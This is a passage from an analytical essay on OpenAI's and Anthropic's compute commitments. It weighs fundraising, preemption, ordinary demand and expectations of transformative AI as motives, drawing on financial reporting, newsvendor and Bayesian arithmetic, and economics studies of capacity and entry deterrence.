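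By mid-November 2025 Oracle's shares had lost their entire gain. They fell again in February 2026, after Oracle announced a plan to raise up to $50 billion for AI infrastructure. The shares opened higher but closed lower after investors took in Oracle's statement that it was "highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments", according to Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle said it was 'highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds'*. AMD's shares, by contrast, were worth $484, almost three times as much as before the OpenAI deal, and its quarterly revenue had grown 45% in a year to a record $13.4 billion.

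The difference probably arises because Oracle must borrow to build data centers before OpenAI pays to use them, while AMD only sells chips. In November 2025, OpenAI's data center partners were on course to owe almost $100 billion tied to its business, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). SoftBank, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion of that to invest in OpenAI or help build its data centers, while OpenAI itself took on little of the risk.

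This borrowing is good evidence that OpenAI's deals bring in money, although most of it goes to the partners. There is less evidence that a supplier's rising share price pays for its investment in OpenAI. Nvidia's shares barely moved, yet it later invested $30 billion. It was already the world's most valuable listed company and could afford that without OpenAI's help.

### Funding rounds and announcements

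OpenAI's funding rounds and its compute announcements have come close together since January 2025.

| Date | Funding | Compute deals |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | Stargate |
| March 2025 | $40 billion round at a $300 billion valuation | |
| July 2025 | | Oracle, 4.5 GW |
| August 2025 | $8.3 billion of the March round arrives; reports of a share sale at $500 billion | |
| September–November 2025 | Share sale at $500 billion goes through in October | Oracle purchase confirmed, then Nvidia, Samsung and SK Hynix, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Amazon |
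| February 2026 | $110 billion at $730 billion before the new money | Amazon extension, more Nvidia capacity |
| June 2026 | Confidential papers for a stock market listing | |
| August 2026 | | Ohio campus |

The order of OpenAI's compute purchases and funding rounds does not by itself show that its announcements serve to raise money. A company that needs more compute must also raise more money, so purchases and funding rounds would alternate even if OpenAI announced nothing. An expanding airline also orders aircraft and raises money at around the same time.

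The dates also don't fit the theory especially well. *OpenAI raises a truly staggering amount of money* (Nusca, 2025) reported that investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. When OpenAI raised the next $8.3 billion that summer, investors offered five times that amount (Fortune, 2025). A week later, Fortune (2025) was discussing the $500 billion valuation. The Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom deals came afterwards, so they can't have caused that increase, though Stargate and the first Oracle agreement might have contributed.

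Expected revenue growth also explains much of the later increase in OpenAI's valuation. In March 2025 the company was worth about 23 times its revenue for that year, which came to $13 billion. In February 2026 it was worth $840 billion, including the new money, or 28 times the $30 billion in revenue forecast for that year, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI secures up to €93bn in record funding deal* (2026). Its valuation had nearly tripled, but its expected revenue had more than doubled. Supporters of the fundraising theory can reply that investors believed the revenue forecast partly because OpenAI had secured the computing power to meet it.

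They can also point out that the $110 billion OpenAI announced in February 2026 came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, which all supply OpenAI's computing or help build it. A supplier profits from OpenAI's orders as well as from its shares, so it can afford to pay more for the shares than an ordinary investor would. The $730 billion valuation is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's worth than if investors without such ties had set it.

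### When the commitments frightened investors

OpenAI's experience in November 2025 suggests that large announcements do not reliably impress investors. The company spent the start of the month defending itself. On a podcast, the investor Brad Gerstner had asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how a company with $13 billion of revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied, according to Fortune (2025). Days later Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government might guarantee OpenAI's loans, then retracted the suggestion. The White House ruled out a bailout. The newsletter Big Technology called the reaction out of proportion to the two remarks and attributed it to OpenAI's close ties to the stock market and the wider economy.

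In January 2026, US Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Altman asking for assurances that OpenAI would not seek a bailout. She cited the company's trillion-dollar commitments and investors' growing fear of an AI bubble.

Friar also defended supplier investment that November. She rejected the word "circular" and argued that the deals were building infrastructure the world needed and that OpenAI had worked to broaden its range of suppliers. She has a point about the infrastructure. In the worst dot-com cases, such as Global Crossing, a fiber-optic company, two companies bought equal amounts from each other to meet their sales targets. When Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips, the result is a working data center. But her defense doesn't address whether the investment makes OpenAI look more valuable than it is.

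The scare in November counts against the simplest version of the fundraising theory, that bigger numbers always help. OpenAI also raised its record round in February while scaling back its purchase commitments. The Irish Times put them at about $600 billion until 2030, compared with $1.4 trillion over eight years in the autumn. The periods differ, so the cut was smaller than it looks, but OpenAI evidently didn't need the larger figure to raise money.

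The theory is hard to test because it can explain a number of any size. Someone who holds it could say, perhaps correctly, that OpenAI gave investors large numbers when they wanted growth and smaller ones when they wanted restraint.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it when it is false. A costly signal is an act too expensive to fake. Michael Spence, who also proposed the theory of idle capacity, used education to explain costly signals in 1973. Employers can't observe ability directly, but if studying is much harder for less able people, a degree shows ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

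In OpenAI's case, the claim is that it will need an enormous amount of computing and be able to pay for it. Signing a deal is a good signal of this if:

cost when the claim is true < benefit of convincing investors < cost when the claim is false

Signing a deal is credible evidence for a company's claim if it would benefit a company whose claim is true and hurt one that is bluffing. A letter of intent fails this test because it costs almost nothing in either case. A contract to pay Oracle $60 billion a year should pass, because a company without enough customers would owe that money for capacity it couldn't use.

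OpenAI's huge commitments are weaker signals than their size suggests because the company cannot lose more than it has. If its customers never materialized, it would go bankrupt, and Oracle and Oracle's lenders would bear most of the loss. Once OpenAI has signed one contract large enough to ruin it, its owners have little more to lose by signing another. Oracle's borrowing is a stronger signal because Oracle will have to repay it, but it reflects the expectations of Oracle's executives, who may know little about OpenAI's unreleased models.

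By this standard, the letters with Nvidia and the memory makers signaled almost no commitment, and the Broadcom term sheet was only a little stronger. The AMD deal was a commitment for one gigawatt and an option on the other five. The Ohio lease falls in the middle, because the rent starts only when SB Energy delivers. The purchases from Oracle and Microsoft are the strongest signals, unless their unpublished terms let OpenAI withdraw easily.

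### Publicity, exaggeration and invented demand

Critics of the deals often conflate three claims: that OpenAI publicizes the deals to help raise money, that it exaggerates their size, and that it would not make them if they did not help it raise money.

There is good evidence that OpenAI uses publicity to raise money. In February 2026 it announced its funding round and its new compute deals in the same post, and two months later it told investors that compute was "the ballgame". But some of the publicity was unavoidable, because US rules require listed companies to disclose major agreements and AMD would have had to reveal its deal with OpenAI anyway. The two companies had agreed to keep the warrant's terms confidential except where the law required disclosure. OpenAI can also show contracts privately to potential investors, so a press release is more useful for reaching its suppliers' shareholders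 and lenders, whom OpenAI needs just as much.

The evidence of exaggeration is mixed. OpenAI and AMD announced a six-gigawatt deal, though OpenAI had committed to buy only one gigawatt. Nvidia's headline figure was $100 billion, but the first $10 billion was not due until the first data center was running, and Waters described the rest as only "pencilled in". These headlines made the deals sound larger and more certain than they were. But OpenAI and Nvidia called their agreement a letter of intent from the start, and AMD disclosed the one-gigawatt commitment on the day of its press release. Suppliers also have a legitimate reason to want to know the most a customer might buy, because they have to plan production.

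The claim that OpenAI would not make these deals if they didn't help it raise money has the least support. OpenAI estimates that its computing capacity tripled in 2025. Binding purchases would also be an odd way to raise money, because they cost far more than they bring in. OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026, when it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. If OpenAI only wanted to impress investors, it could have stopped at letters of intent, which attract much of the same attention and cost almost nothing. Fundraising could explain why OpenAI signed so many letters of intent and announced them at their largest possible size, but it doesn't explain the contracts with Oracle and Microsoft well.

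## The case that OpenAI expects demand and AI progress to fill the capacity

OpenAI says it is buying so much computing power because it expects to use all of it. Its leaders argue that customers already want more than OpenAI can supply, and that future AI systems, including ones that do AI research, will need far more computing than today's. Sam Altman gave both reasons in October 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. He said it was "brutally difficult" to find enough infrastructure for existing demand, and that OpenAI was making such big bets because he had never been more optimistic about its research.

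Only the research reason says much about OpenAI's timelines, meaning when its leaders expect transformative AI.

### Demand that OpenAI could not serve

Altman responded in a November 2025 post to critics who were asking how OpenAI would pay for its plans. He expected annualized revenue to pass $20 billion that year, against commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, SpaceDaily reported. He said OpenAI wasn't building more gradually because the risk of having too little computing power was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much", as quoted by PC Gamer. According to CIOL, he cited as evidence the limits OpenAI was placing on customers' use and the features it had delayed.

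Anyone who used the products could run into those limits, but they are weak evidence about demand in 2030. A shortage in 2025 shows that OpenAI had arranged too little capacity a year or two before. OpenAI also gives much of its service away, and people will use more of a free product than they would pay for.

Altman has called compute the "literal key" to revenue growth, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"*. In December 2025 he said that a constant shortage of computing power was holding back OpenAI's sales, as Wallstreetcn's *Altman faces $1.4 trillion skepticism* (2025) reported. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity and annualized revenue of a little over $20 billion, or about $10.5 billion per gigawatt.

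Anthropic's growth in 2026 suggests that "literal key" is too strong. *IPO前的军备竞赛*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by September, while OpenAI's was just over $40 billion in July. Yet OpenAI estimated that it had more computing capacity than Anthropic. A company needs enough compute to serve its customers, but it also needs a product they want.

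Altman's argument that demand will keep growing relies on arithmetic he called sloppy. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. He guessed that a leading AI company's best models produce about 10 trillion tokens a day and that the average person produces about 20,000 a day. Eight billion people would then produce 160 trillion, sixteen times as much as the company. He expected a single company's models to produce more than all of humanity, then 10 times as much, and then 100 times as much, which would be 1,600 times his estimate of a company's current output.

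*Sam Altman's Explanation*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes the passage and accepts that people may use vastly more tokens. But it doubts that OpenAI's revenue will grow to match, because the price of each token keeps falling. OpenAI needs that revenue growth to pay its suppliers. The newsletter's example is Illumina, which sells gene-sequencing machines. Its customers sequenced much more DNA as the cost fell, yet its revenue was on course to be about the same in 2026 as in 2021. OpenAI also has to compete with Google, which can afford to keep prices low.

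### How much to buy before demand is known

Operations researchers call the choice of how much to order before demand is known the newsvendor problem. A street seller orders newspapers each morning without knowing how many people will buy one. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and each missed sale costs the seller the profit on a paper. Over many days, the seller earns the most by ordering up to the point where:

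chance that the order covers demand = (revenue − cost) ÷ revenue

Suppose a gigawatt brings in $30 billion a year if customers use it and costs $12 billion a year either way. The formula gives (30 − 12) ÷ 30, or 60%. An extra gigawatt is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 40%, because at 40% its expected revenue equals its $12 billion cost. The company should therefore buy up to the 60th percentile of its demand forecast, which is more than it expects to need. This reasoning doesn't require the company to believe in transformative AI.

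In the earlier example, a company's forecasts for 2030 range from 6 to 14 GW. If every level in that range is equally likely, the median is 10 GW and the 60th percentile is 10.8 GW. Widening the range to 2 to 18 GW leaves the median unchanged but raises the 60th percentile to 11.6 GW. Uncertainty about demand is a reason to buy more here, because an unserved customer costs the company more than an idle machine does.

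The answer depends heavily on revenue per gigawatt.

| Illustrative case, at a cost of $12 billion per gigawatt-year | Buy up to this percentile of forecast demand |
|---|---|
| Customers pay $30 billion per gigawatt | 60th |
| Each gigawatt of unmet demand also loses $10 billion of later sales | 70th |
| Customers pay $24 billion | 50th |
| Prices fall and customers pay $20 billion | 40th |

Buying above the median makes sense only if revenue is more than twice the cost, leaving aside any customers who never come back. It isn't clear that OpenAI's revenue is that high. In late 2025 it earned $10.5 billion per gigawatt, less than the $12 billion cost, though some of its capacity was training models and earned nothing directly. If half of it served customers, that half earned about $21 billion per gigawatt, which would justify buying at the 43rd percentile. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*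 (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against compute costs of $5.6 billion, which would justify roughly the 52nd percentile. Two quarters earlier, Anthropic had taken in less than 70 cents for each dollar of compute. These figures are only a rough guide because they are averages, and the rule applies to the last gigawatt bought.

Under the newsvendor rule, a company paying $30 billion a gigawatt would keep buying capacity until it had a 60% chance of having more than it needed. Altman wrote in his post that a shortage was both more likely than a surplus and more damaging. If he was right, the rule implies that OpenAI had still not bought enough, even with $1.4 trillion of commitments.

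Either Altman was wrong or he expected enormous demand. The rule takes the demand forecast as given and adds only 8% to the median order in the 6-to-14 GW example, so it can't explain why a company would plan for many times its present size. According to Energy Daily, Altman's post projected revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, partly from robots, AI-powered scientific discovery and consumer devices that OpenAI had not yet released. At $12 billion per gigawatt a year, the 30 GW that OpenAI wants by 2030 would cost $360 billion a year. For annualized revenue to match that by the end of 2030, it would have to grow about 64% a year from the $50 billion OpenAI reached in November 2026. It more than doubled in the year before that.

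Sustaining 64% for four years would be extraordinary for a company of that size, but OpenAI has grown faster before, and the forecast doesn't require AI that transforms the economy. Ordinary demand can account for most of the plan, provided that OpenAI's leaders are very optimistic about their products. The weak point of this explanation is that it depends on which products they have in mind. Selling more subscriptions to office workers is ordinary demand, but if "scientific discovery" means AI that does the work of whole laboratories, then part of the revenue forecast assumes transformative AI.

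### Compute for automated researchers

OpenAI has been open about wanting AI to do its research. On a livestream in October 2025, it set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, covered these goals together with the spending plan. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later described the aim as "a whole research lab in a data center", according to a summary of Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026).

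If OpenAI succeeds in automating AI research, it could fill a data center with that work, even without new customers. Its research staff is now limited by how many capable people it can hire. With automated researchers, the limit would be computing power, which OpenAI would need both to run more copies of them and to carry out their experiments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had met the first goal. OpenAI defines an "intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, AI agents in the research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" that could matter more as automation removes other bottlenecks. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful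 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The cost of running these agents has risen quickly. The median researcher used $14 of computing a day in late March 2026 and over $600 by mid-August, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about OpenAI's figures. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the median for October at $2,400. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users used $23,000 a day. By then agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but they failed at 75% of the harder coding jobs for serving models.

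These sums are still small compared with the contracts. If a thousand researchers each used $23,000 a day at the prices customers pay, the yearly bill would be $8.4 billion, about a seventh of what OpenAI is due to pay Oracle in an average year. But the median researcher's use rose about 170-fold in seven months. Another rise of that size would bring the bill for a thousand typical researchers to around $150 billion a year. These figures leave out the training runs and experiments that the agents help set up, which probably use much more computing than the agents themselves.

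OpenAI's researchers also seem able to use whatever computing they have. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers used the freed chips for work on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, though this work was presumably less valuable.

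This affects the newsvendor rule, which assumed that leftover stock is worthless. A gigawatt that customers don't want can still train models. If it is worth something to research, the formula becomes:

chance that the order covers demand = (revenue − cost) ÷ (revenue − value of spare capacity)

If spare capacity is worth $6 billion per gigawatt, the company should buy enough to cover the 75th percentile of its demand forecast instead of the 60th. If it is worth the full $12 billion, a surplus costs nothing, and the only limit is how much the company can obtain. Expecting transformative AI can therefore lead OpenAI to order more even if its forecast of customer demand stays the same. A leader who thinks automated researchers will soon use computing power to improve AI should value spare gigawatts highly.

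But training models isn't by itself evidence of such a belief. Altman said in December 2025 that OpenAI would be profitable "way, way earlier" if its training costs were not growing so much. Any AI company would need a lot of computing for research even if its leaders expected only steady improvement, because if it stopped training, it would soon lose its customers to a rival with a better model.

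### How a lab can expect powerful AI and still hold back

Expecting transformative AI soon doesn't necessarily lead a company to order huge amounts of computing power, or Anthropic would have been among the most aggressive buyers. In February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that there was roughly an even chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI that matches Nobel Prize winners across many fields, within one to three years, perhaps sooner. Yet he had been criticizing other companies for reckless spending. Patel asked why someone with that forecast wouldn't buy every chip available.

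Amodei answered that he was much less sure about when the money would arrive. Companies take time to adopt new technology, and even a cure for a disease has to be tested and manufactured. He thought the trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the technology by one or two years, and could imagine five, but a data center's bills start on a fixed date.

He used Anthropic as an example. Its annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of computing a year to match, a five-year contract would commit it to spending $5 trillion. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, there would be "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

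Smaller orders would not remove the danger, because errors in a growth rate compound. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion after two years, a quarter of the $1 trillion forecast. A company that had committed only two-thirds of its expected revenue would owe $667 billion that year and be more than $400 billion short. If tenfold growth arrived a year late, revenue would be $100 billion and the shortfall would destroy the company, even though a one-year error is tiny for a forecast of transformative AI.

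The newsvendor rule leaves out the risk of bankruptcy. A newspaper seller who orders too many papers can try again the next day, so it makes sense to maximize average profit. An AI company makes only a few bets of this size and may not survive losing one. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth so that it can pay its bills if demand disappoints, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). In the example with forecasts from 6 to 14 GW, the 10th percentile is 6.8 GW and the 60th is 10.8 GW. One company could therefore order more than 50% more capacity than another with the same forecast, only because it is less afraid of bankruptcy. The difference would be smaller if Amodei meant the 10th percentile as a check on solvency rather than the amount to buy, which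 he may have.

Patel was not satisfied, and said he would "happily" pay $5 trillion to run a real country of geniuses. He argued that if existing companies were slow to hire the geniuses, they could start their own companies or improve themselves by working on AI research. A lab that held back could also fall behind a rival that didn't. He suggested that Amodei's caution would suit someone who thought the trillions were ten years away.

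Amodei rejected that and said he found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. His better reply was that returns to computing power are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling brings a similar improvement and each added dollar buys less than the one before. In his example, a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute and raises the research share from 50% to 70% spends an extra $20 billion to train a model with 1.4 times the computing power. It might do better to spend that money on serving customers or hiring good engineers.

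Patel and Amodei disagree about the value of spare capacity in the formula above. Patel thinks a country of geniuses could make good use of almost any amount of computing, so a surplus would hardly matter. Amodei thinks the value falls quickly once research already has tens of billions of dollars a year. OpenAI's evidence from August shows that researchers will find some use for spare chips, but not whether that use is worth $12 billion per gigawatt.

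Amodei's argument implies that a company that limits its spending may still expect powerful AI very soon. It also makes heavy spending harder to interpret, though it doesn't imply that heavy spenders have long timelines. OpenAI may have bought more computing power than Anthropic in 2025 because its leaders were more confident about sales, or because they were more willing to risk bankruptcy.

### What Anthropic did when its sales surged

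Anthropic's plans then grew quickly. In December 2025 it had told investors that it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. By September 2026, according to 龙, The Information had counted agreements for at least 14.8 GW that could cost $517 billion over about a decade. 龙 attributes the rush to demand for two Anthropic products, Claude Code and Cowork. Anthropic's later filings for its stock market listing gave a larger total. Some of these agreements may let Anthropic leave early or use less than the full amount.

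| Date | Anthropic's annualized revenue | Compute plans and commitments |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About $9 billion | Plan to spend $180 billion on servers through 2029 |
| April 2026 | Over $30 billion | |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion | |
| September 2026 | Over $65 billion | Agreements worth up to $517 billion over about a decade |
| November 2026 | | $900.9 billion of obligations running to 2045, mostly for compute, including $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 |

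If the spending is averaged evenly, most of the increase from $180 billion to $517 billion comes from the longer period. The original plan averages $45 billion a year over the four years from 2026 to 2029, and the agreements average about $52 billion a year over ten years. According to the November filing, which allows a fairer comparison, Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its obligations to fall between October 2026 and the end of 2030. That is $106 billion a year, or 2.4 times the rate in the original plan. Anthropic's revenue had grown about sevenfold in the meantime.

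Amodei's timelines can't explain that increase, because they had hardly changed. He told Patel that he had long ago guessed such AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he was still saying one to three years. But customers were paying Anthropic much more. By September, its revenue had exceeded even the roughly $48 billion it would have reached by growing tenfold a year, a pace Amodei had refused to bet on. Anthropic had planned for low growth, and it bought more capacity because it had far more customers than expected.

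This is fairly strong evidence that sales drive spending at Anthropic. It isn't conclusive, because the products that brought in the revenue were also evidence of rapid AI progress, which could have made Amodei more confident about the technology. But in that case one would expect commitments to grow at least as fast as revenue, and they grew more slowly.

The computing bills now look less frightening. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, about a year's revenue at its September rate. It is still exposed because it can't leave its computing contracts, while the people and businesses that pay for Claude are free to stop whenever they like, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. OpenAI relies more on consumers, whom Amodei considers more fickle than businesses.

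Anthropic's experience also partly supports Altman's argument. Too little compute turned out to be the likelier problem in 2026, as he had said, and Kim said Claude often went down that spring because too many people were using it. One good year doesn't show that Altman's bet was wise when he made it. Anthropic was also able to order much more compute once the demand appeared, so its caution hurt it less than one would expect from Altman's argument.

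At the end of 2025, OpenAI planned to spend $1.4 trillion on computing power over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times its annualized revenue at the time, compared with five times for Anthropic's plan. Different AI timelines don't explain this gap, because both companies expected very powerful AI within a few years and Anthropic's public forecast was, if anything, earlier. Anthropic's compute spending is now growing faster than OpenAI's, fourfold a year compared with threefold, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

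Lenders are a useful comparison because they have little reason to care about transformative AI. Shareholders in an AI company could become very rich if it builds such a system, but lenders get only the agreed interest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Much of the financing was arranged before revenue rose sharply in 2026. Apparently these lenders thought that ordinary customers, or at least someone, would pay for the capacity.

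Suppliers often agreed to cover lenders' losses. Broadcom promised to do so on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion in loans for Google's AI chips if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt. The unprotected loans are better evidence of confidence in Anthropic's sales, but they are a small part of the total.

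### Whether revenue only sets the limit

People who see the spending as a sign that OpenAI expects transformative AI soon have a good reply to this. A company can spend only what it can afford, however much it wants to buy. If the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic want far more compute than they can afford, their spending will rise and fall with revenue whatever they believe about timelines. Short timelines could still be the reason they want so much compute, with revenue limiting how much they can buy.

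If the reply is right, a lab with short timelines will spend close to its limit. Anthropic doesn't seem to have done so. Amodei said Anthropic chose to commit less than it might have, and Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth for companies like Anthropic. By October 2026 Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had spent only $482 million on its own buildings and equipment in the first half of the year, according to Tully. Some of the cash is a cushion against bills it can't cancel, and no amount of money could have bought much new capacity for the same year. Even so, Anthropic's own sales forecast seems to have limited its spending more than any shortage of funds did.

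OpenAI fits the reply better. It committed to spending well beyond its revenue and relied on its suppliers' credit. Altman told Stratechery that he expected OpenAI's revenue to pay for the deals eventually, and that OpenAI was working on ways to help its partners finance them in the meantime. He called it a "company scale bet". But a founder who only expected ChatGPT to become as widely used as Google's search engine might have pushed just as hard against the same limit.

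The size of the plan gives some idea of how far OpenAI's expectations about AI timelines explain its buying. Amodei estimated that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 GW in 2026 and that this was tripling each year, which would bring it to about 300 GW in 2029. OpenAI's target of 30 GW by 2030 would be a tenth of that. If each gigawatt earned $30 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $900 billion a year, less than 2% of the $50 trillion that Patel roughly estimated for all human wages. For a company that expected to replace a large share of the world's labor by 2030, 30 GW would be a modest order, and only limits on money, chips or electricity would explain why it hadn't ordered more.

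## How the motives can be told apart

A company would place very large chip orders if it wanted to keep chips from its rivals, wanted to impress investors, expected transformative AI, or was struggling to serve its customers. The size of OpenAI's purchases is therefore not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how little size matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI's leaders expect transformative AI soon. Suppose also that purchases this large are 80% likely if they do and 70% likely if they don't, because OpenAI has other good reasons to buy. The observer's revised belief should be:

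(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.24 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 33%

The purchases raise the probability that OpenAI expects transformative AI by only three percentage points, from 30% to 33%. How astonishing they are makes no difference. If they were 8% likely if OpenAI expected transformative AI and 7% likely if it didn't, the probability would still be 33%, because only the ratio between those two figures matters.

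Counting the deals doesn't help much either, because they aren't independent. Whatever led OpenAI to sign with Nvidia probably also led it to sign with AMD. Ten independent pieces of evidence with the same ratio would raise the belief to 62%, but ten related deals would raise it less. An observer learns far more from a fact that fits only one explanation. If a fact is 80% likely if OpenAI expects transformative AI and only 20% likely otherwise, seeing it once raises the belief from 30% to 63%.

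### How economists have looked for these motives elsewhere

Idle capacity can be a sign that a company is trying to keep rivals out, but *Entry Deterring Capacity in the Texas Lodging Industry* (Conlin and Kadiyali, 2004) lists several innocent reasons for it. A company may expect growth, have built for demand that has since fallen, or need spare room for busy periods. Conlin and Kadiyali studied 3,830 Texas hotels and found more empty rooms in markets that a few owners dominated, and among owners with a large share of the local market. They thought deterrence was the most likely reason but could not rule out the others.

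One way around the problem is to compare established companies with newcomers. *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) did this for 38 chemical products, examining how decisions to build a plant depended on factors such as industry growth and the number of existing plants. If established companies were building to keep others out, they would probably build in different circumstances from newcomers. The two groups mostly behaved alike, and established companies rarely built excess capacity to deter entry. A companion paper, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, found that established companies in concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer arrived. A large expansion can therefore be a reaction to a rival's move rather than an attempt to prevent it.

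Lieberman could see which companies had built plants across dozens of markets. OpenAI is a single case, and its accounts show little about its capacity because its partners own most of the buildings and machines. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reported that OpenAI had no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in a quarter.

Ellison and Ellison (2011) compared markets where deterrence might work with markets where it would be pointless. They looked at 63 drugs that lost patent protection in the United States between 1986 and 1992 and so faced competition from cheaper generic copies. Generic makers ignore a drug with tiny sales, and they will copy a very popular one whatever its owner does, so the owner can influence their decision only in medium-sized markets. Under certain conditions, a company that isn't trying to deter anyone will spend steadily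 more or steadily less as markets get larger. A break from that pattern in medium-sized markets therefore suggests deterrence.

For drug makers, the unusual behavior would be to advertise less. A generic contains the same chemical as the original, and pharmacists often substitute it, so advertising the original also creates demand for the generic. Ellison and Ellison divided the drugs into five groups by revenue. No drug in the lowest-revenue group faced a generic within three years, compared with 43% in the second-lowest group and at least 80% in each of the top three. Relative to sales, companies promoted drugs in the second-lowest group through visits to doctors about a quarter as much as drugs in the groups on either side.

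One would expect that pattern from deterrence, but the evidence is weak. The departure from a steady trend was statistically significant in one test but not in another. The number of dosages and forms in which companies sold each drug showed no such pattern. Ellison and Ellison also warned that they had run many tests and found few significant results. A later study of American drive-in theaters between 1945 and 1957 found stronger evidence. Owners were most likely to enter early to block competitors in medium-sized markets, according to Compass Lexecon's *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (2026).

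By the same logic, OpenAI would gain most from holding back rivals whose growth was uncertain. Google will build data centers whatever OpenAI does, and there is no need to deter a startup that has no money. In 2025 Anthropic was probably between the two. But the Ellisons could compare 63 drugs with known patent dates and revenues, whereas OpenAI faces all its rivals at once in much the same market.

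The best evidence that companies use capacity to block rivals comes from American casinos. *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence* (Cookson, 2018) found that existing casinos expanded in response to plans for a new casino nearby when it was uncertain whether the newcomer would open, but not when its arrival was assured. This difference is hard to explain by local demand alone, since strong demand would be a reason to expand in both cases. An average expansion of 2,300 square feet was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher chance that the newcomer's plan would fail.

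The casinos' responses to the same plans also depended on their debt. Those with little debt expanded by 30%, while heavily indebted ones did not expand, according to *Leverage and strategic preemption* (Cookson, 2017). OpenAI is hard to classify this way. It had no debt on its books in June 2026, but a contract to pay for computing for years can limit a company as much as a loan does.

Cookson could observe each planned casino, how likely it was to open and what became of it. An equivalent study of OpenAI would need a dated record of the capacity its rivals were negotiating for, including deals that fell through. Outsiders usually hear of a rival's negotiations only when they succeed, so they can't tell whether OpenAI ordered capacity because Anthropic was about to.

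### Announced mills that companies never built

Many of OpenAI's deals are still plans. The closest parallel is in the paper business, where a company could announce a mill it might never build, in the hope that rivals would drop theirs. In *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, Christensen and Caves (1997) studied announced expansions in eleven North American pulp and paper industries to find out which ones companies later abandoned.

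In less concentrated industries, companies were more likely to abandon a project after rivals announced unexpected projects, but in industries with a few large producers, such announcements made companies more likely to finish. Only a handful of companies buy computing power by the gigawatt, so if they behave like the large paper producers, an OpenAI announcement could push Google or Anthropic to build more.

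The best predictor of abandonment was a variable labeled "no date", which presumably marks projects announced without a completion date. In a supplement to the paper, Christensen and Caves estimated that it multiplied the odds of abandonment by about 30, which would raise a 5% chance of abandonment to roughly 60%. Companies with small market shares announced a disproportionate number of projects and also abandoned more, partly because more of their projects were on new sites, where more can go wrong than in adding a machine to an existing mill. Christensen and Caves also tried six measures of a company's record of completing earlier projects, but none reliably predicted whether it would finish the next one.

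This helps judge how seriously to take an announcement, but less so why a company made it, because a company can abandon a mill it sincerely meant to build or complete one it announced mainly to frighten competitors. Christensen and Caves also knew how each project had ended. Nobody can yet make the same count for OpenAI, because many of its agreements run to 2029 or later.

### What each explanation predicts

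The table gives the evidence one would expect if each explanation were the main reason for OpenAI's purchases.

| Evidence | Preemption | Fundraising narrative | Expectation of transformative AI | Ordinary demand | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
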